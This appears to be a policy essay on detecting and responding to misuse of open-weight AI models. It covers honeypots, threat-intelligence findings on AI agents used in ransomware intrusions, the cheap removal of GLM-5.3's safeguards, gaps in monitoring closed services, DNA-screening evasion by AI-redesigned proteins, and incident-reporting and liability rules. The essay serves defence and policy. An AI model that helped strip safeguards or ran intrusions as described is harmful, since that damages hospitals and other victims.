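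Most visitors to a decoy reveal very little. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that looked like badly configured AI servers and received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Roughly three-quarters of the requests were only checks of what was there, such as which models the server offered. Only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate something.

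Decoys can also contain bait that investigators can trace. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes filling decoys with fake cloud credentials that trigger an alert whenever someone uses them. Over six days, one operator stole 53 of them and tried them on an Amazon AI service within ten seconds of each theft. One attempt came from a machine that had never contacted a decoy, so the decoys would have missed it without the credential alert.

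Decoys work best against attackers who search the whole internet for easy targets. Someone who has already chosen a particular hospital, or who gets in by deceiving an employee, may never encounter a decoy.

### What attackers leave behind

Security companies write threat-intelligence reports about real attacks, using the programs, logs and messages left on victims' machines or, sometimes, on the attackers' own.

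*Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) describes how the security group Cisco Talos examined 6,360 files on a server that a hacking group had left exposed. The files included target lists and scanning records covering more than 650,000 systems. Talos found strong signs of AI assistance in only 209 files, about 3%, and the evidence for the rest was mixed or inconclusive. The logs showed extensive scanning but much less evidence of successful break-ins, so AI may have helped the group attempt far more than it achieved.

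A similar mistake exposed a group working with two ransomware gangs. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that the security company SOCRadar examined an open directory and found 8,257 messages from 133 sessions. AI agents carried out attacks against an estimated 62 organisations, with a person approving each step. The agents used commercial models through an online service, so in principle somebody else could have noticed the misuse. A more careful group running a downloaded model would have left investigators much less to find.

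The most useful overall count comes from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports since January 2023. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks, 177 of them from 2026 and 80 from 2025. It grades 146 as confirmed, 110 as strongly supported and 33 as suspected. AI only assisted a person in 197 cases, ran part of the attack semi-autonomously in 67 and acted on its own in 25. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompting to frameworks in which several agents work together.

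The compilers warn that they count what people noticed and wrote up, not what happened. Some of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for AI. Only 57 of the 289 cases have two or more independent publishers, so many depend on one company's judgement.

### Misuse of comparable closed services

Companies that run closed models can see criminals' requests. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of closed services to infer what people may be doing with downloaded models of similar ability. For example, The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes a campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent, got into the administrator pages of 429 websites and took records from four organisations. Defenders can reasonably assume that someone could attempt the same with GLM-5.3.

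This method misses anyone who chose an open-weight model to avoid being watched, and those people may behave differently from users of closed services. It also depends on how well companies monitor their own services. The hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies set off only ten warnings. Monitoring closed services is a better way to learn which kinds of misuse exist than how common they are.

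### DNA orders and disease surveillance

An attacker who has a dangerous genetic sequence on a computer usually still needs someone to manufacture the DNA. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works no matter which AI model the customer used, if any. It misses orders to companies that don't screen and attacks that need no manufactured DNA.

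AI can weaken these checks by redesigning a harmful protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. In a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested screening software on tens of thousands of AI-redesigned proteins. The software missed many of them at first, but after updates it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This is a strong result for a defence that companies can update centrally, though nobody made the proteins to see which were harmful, and the updates protect only companies that install them.

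Disease surveillance begins later, when people are already infected. Doctors report unusual cases, and laboratories look for genetic traces of viruses in wastewater. Researchers in Houston found measles in wastewater collected on 7 January 2025, ten days before health officials confirmed two cases in the same area. They knew to look for measles, but finding an engineered virus might require sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and makes a faint signal easier to miss.

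Detecting an outbreak ten days earlier could save many lives by allowing hospitals to isolate patients sooner. Early detection would not show that anyone had released the virus deliberately, let alone that an AI model had helped.

### What a lack of reported attacks shows

In early October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public, Nathan Lambert wrote in his AI newsletter, Interconnects, that he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". His article, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. He expected that such a release would have led to more incidents, but no sudden jump in danger.

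Lambert's argument is strong against the most alarming forecasts. If GLM-5.3 had let criminals cripple power grids within weeks, the blackouts would have been obvious without forensic work. Past predictions also give some reason for doubt. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* notes that experts have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s and it has never come. CTC at West Point's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible and reliable tools to sophisticated ones. That preference is less reassuring about open-weight models, which are getting cheaper and easier to use.

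The silence says much less about attacks on individual hospitals or companies. For the public to learn that GLM-5.3 had played a part in one, the victim would have to notice the attack, investigators would have to recognise the use of AI and identify the model, and someone would have to publish the finding. *AI Hacking Incidents* gives a figure for one of these steps: 119 of its 289 cases, or 41%, name a model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that victims notice 80% of attacks within a month, investigators recognise AI in half of those, and half of the findings come out in that time. The chance that any one attack would produce a public report naming GLM-5.3 is then:

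**0.8 × 0.5 × 0.41 × 0.5 ≈ 0.08**

Even after five separate attacks, there would be about a 65% chance of no such report. The true figure could be higher or lower, but a month without one could still include several serious attacks.

The 41% is probably too high for open-weight models. Anthropic can search its own records and confirm that an attacker used Claude, but Z.ai has no such records for a copy of GLM-5.3 running on a criminal's server. Investigators may find code that looks AI-written but be unable to tell which model wrote it, and one attack may involve several models. Published cases will therefore tend to understate the role of open-weight models.

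Later that month, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call it "Black October". The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that one of the flaws, PHP2Shell, let attackers reach password data and login secrets at a European government body, and that investigators saw signs of an AI agent. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) describes attacks using the same flaw that hit targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. Investigators linked the hackers to China. Tracing an attack to a country is already hard, and signs of an AI agent do not identify its model.

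Lambert (2026) returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and should have explained what he meant by "fine". He now expects an expensive period of adjustment for the software industry. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step, since someone who can exploit a browser still has to get people to visit a malicious page.

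Black October does not settle the argument. A disclosed flaw is not an attack, and many disclosures may come from defenders using AI to find flaws before attackers do. Lambert takes reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, but they could equally mean that it has little capacity left for the next model.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to judge future risks only by past experience. This matters particularly for open-weight models because people may become able to do more with the same weights over time. It would be just as mistaken to treat every month without known attacks as proof of hidden ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", in which case waiting for one spectacular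 attack would be a poor way to measure the danger.

Both sides could make the evidence more useful by stating in advance what they expect to see. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. Stephen Casper and his three co-authors also look for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to such an attack. Investigators could compare a real attack with the predictions, and governments can address the mistakes beforehand. Predictions about how an attack will happen cannot show how likely it is, so forecasters would also need to give dates and probabilities.

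### When a released model proves dangerous

Tse and colleagues accept that if a developer discovers an unacceptable danger after release, many organisations have to respond. They mention shared early warnings and incident response, but don't say who would run them. The response would need at least five steps.

| Step | Who would act | Closest experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Warn defenders | Auditors, the developer and national cybersecurity agencies | Audits and warnings about GLM-5.3 |
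| Repair exposed systems | Software makers and their customers | Project Glasswing and Black October |
| Remove copies | Hosting platforms | Hugging Face's removal of a GLM-5.3 derivative |
| Publish a safer successor | The developer | OpenAI's withdrawal of a faulty GPT-4o update, a closed model |
| Preserve evidence | Victims, investigators, platforms and computing providers | Talos's analysis of the exposed server |

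These were real events, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA has also run rehearsals. In 2024 it held two tabletop exercises with AI companies, in which participants talked through security incidents involving AI, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information. The exercises were useful practice for the first step, but no public exercise appears to have covered all five steps for a model that nobody could recall.

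CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about 20 days after the weights were released, and Anthropic published its own after about 32. A hospital can do little if it knows only that a model can write exploits. It needs a warning that lists the affected products, a temporary precaution for each, and the signs of an attack. Researchers usually wait up to 90 days before publishing the details of a software flaw. If thousands of people can run a model that finds the same flaw, that wait protects users less, and a shorter one makes sense.

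**Repairs.** A typical organisation takes 43 days to patch a flaw fully, while attacks now reach a new AI server within a couple of hours. Organisations therefore need faster measures, such as disconnecting a vulnerable system from the internet, restricting who may log in or turning off the affected feature. A hospital should decide beforehand which systems it can disconnect without endangering patients, since it will not have time to work this out during an attack.

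Removing a dangerous model makes it less convenient to obtain, but releasing a safer successor does more for honest users, who will switch if it works as well and costs no more. Inference providers could move thousands of customers to it at once. Criminals would keep the old version, so a successor is useful when a model gives bad medical advice but does little when the model helps with ransomware.

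**Evidence** comes last in the table, but collecting it has to start before the repairs, because reinstalling a computer can erase the attacker's traces. Victims should copy their logs and any malicious programs. Cloud companies and inference providers should keep the records of the accounts involved, and a platform that removes a model should keep a sealed copy with the uploader's details. If police later seize a suspect's machine, they could compare the weights on it with that copy.

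AI can help with the analysis. Talos used ordinary software to reduce about 15 gigabytes of files to a one-megabyte summary, then used language models to connect scripts with their logs and reconstruct the timeline. The models were good at describing what had happened and explaining why attempts had failed. Their conclusions about the group's intentions, or about whether AI had written a file, needed much more human checking. Investigators have to keep the original files because they cannot settle a later dispute with only a summary.

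One organisation should also have authority to coordinate the response for each type of misuse. A national cybersecurity agency is the obvious choice for hacking, and a health agency for biological misuse. Governments should choose these agencies before an emergency and keep a list of people to call at the main platforms and developers, including the Chinese ones.

### Who has to report an incident

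California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

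These deadlines suit closed models better than open ones, because a developer can report only what it discovers. The definition of an incident is also narrow. For misuse, California's law mainly covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A ransomware attack that closed one hospital for a week would probably not qualify, although several such attacks with the same model would be an important warning.

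California's law also lets members of the public report incidents. A hospital's security staff are more likely than Z.ai to find evidence that an attacker used GLM-5.3, so public reports may matter more for open-weight models than the developer's duty to report. Public reporting would work better if organisations that already have to report cyberattacks also had to record any evidence of AI use, including the model's name if known. Investigators could then measure how often open-weight models appear in reported attacks instead of relying on what companies choose to publish.

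A national rule would help combine the states' records. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that Congress could create an incident-reporting system for AI. He is mainly concerned with testing failures inside AI companies, which he attributes to faulty test environments rather than to models outsmarting their developers. A system limited to such failures would miss most misuse of downloaded models.

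### Who is responsible for a modified model

In the EU, providers of open-weight models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, test them adversarially, protect them from theft, and track and report serious incidents. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a rough test of what counts as significant: whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards, at the reported cost of $1,200, would take at most about 400 accelerator-hours. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to:

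**400 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ operations**

This is less than a two-thousandth of the threshold. The test sensibly exempts small businesses that adapt a model to their own work, but it would also exempt someone who strips the safeguards from a dangerous model and shares the result. The broader wording about systemic risk could still cover that person, since removing safeguards may greatly increase the risk with very little computing. Regulators should say explicitly that it does, instead of leaving a court to decide after an attack.

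China's approach currently relies more on guidance. The standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 calls on developers and open-source communities to write shared rules and tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model. This could improve ordinary users' behaviour, but it would do little about an anonymous uploader abroad.

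None of these rules settles who should pay when a modified model causes harm. Suppose Z.ai publishes a model, a second person removes its safeguards, a platform distributes the result and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. The criminal is responsible but may be impossible to find or too poor to pay. The person who removed the safeguards has a weak defence if they advertised the modified model for attacks, and a better one if they offered it for research. The platform's liability would depend partly on whether it ignored warnings.

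The hardest question, which Tse and colleagues regard as open, is how much responsibility the original developer bears. The developer can argue that whoever deliberately broke the safeguards is to blame. But if it knows that anyone can remove them for about $1,200, it can foresee that someone will. Making the developer liable for every resulting crime could end the release of useful models, while excusing it completely would give it little reason to run a worst-case test.

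Even under a clear liability rule, the hospital would probably have to prove that the attacker used a GLM model and that the model made a difference before it could win damages from Z.ai. Often it could prove neither. Duties that apply before any harm occurs are easier to enforce, because the regulator does not need to know which model a criminal used. It can check whether a developer ran a worst-case test and whether a platform acted on a warning.
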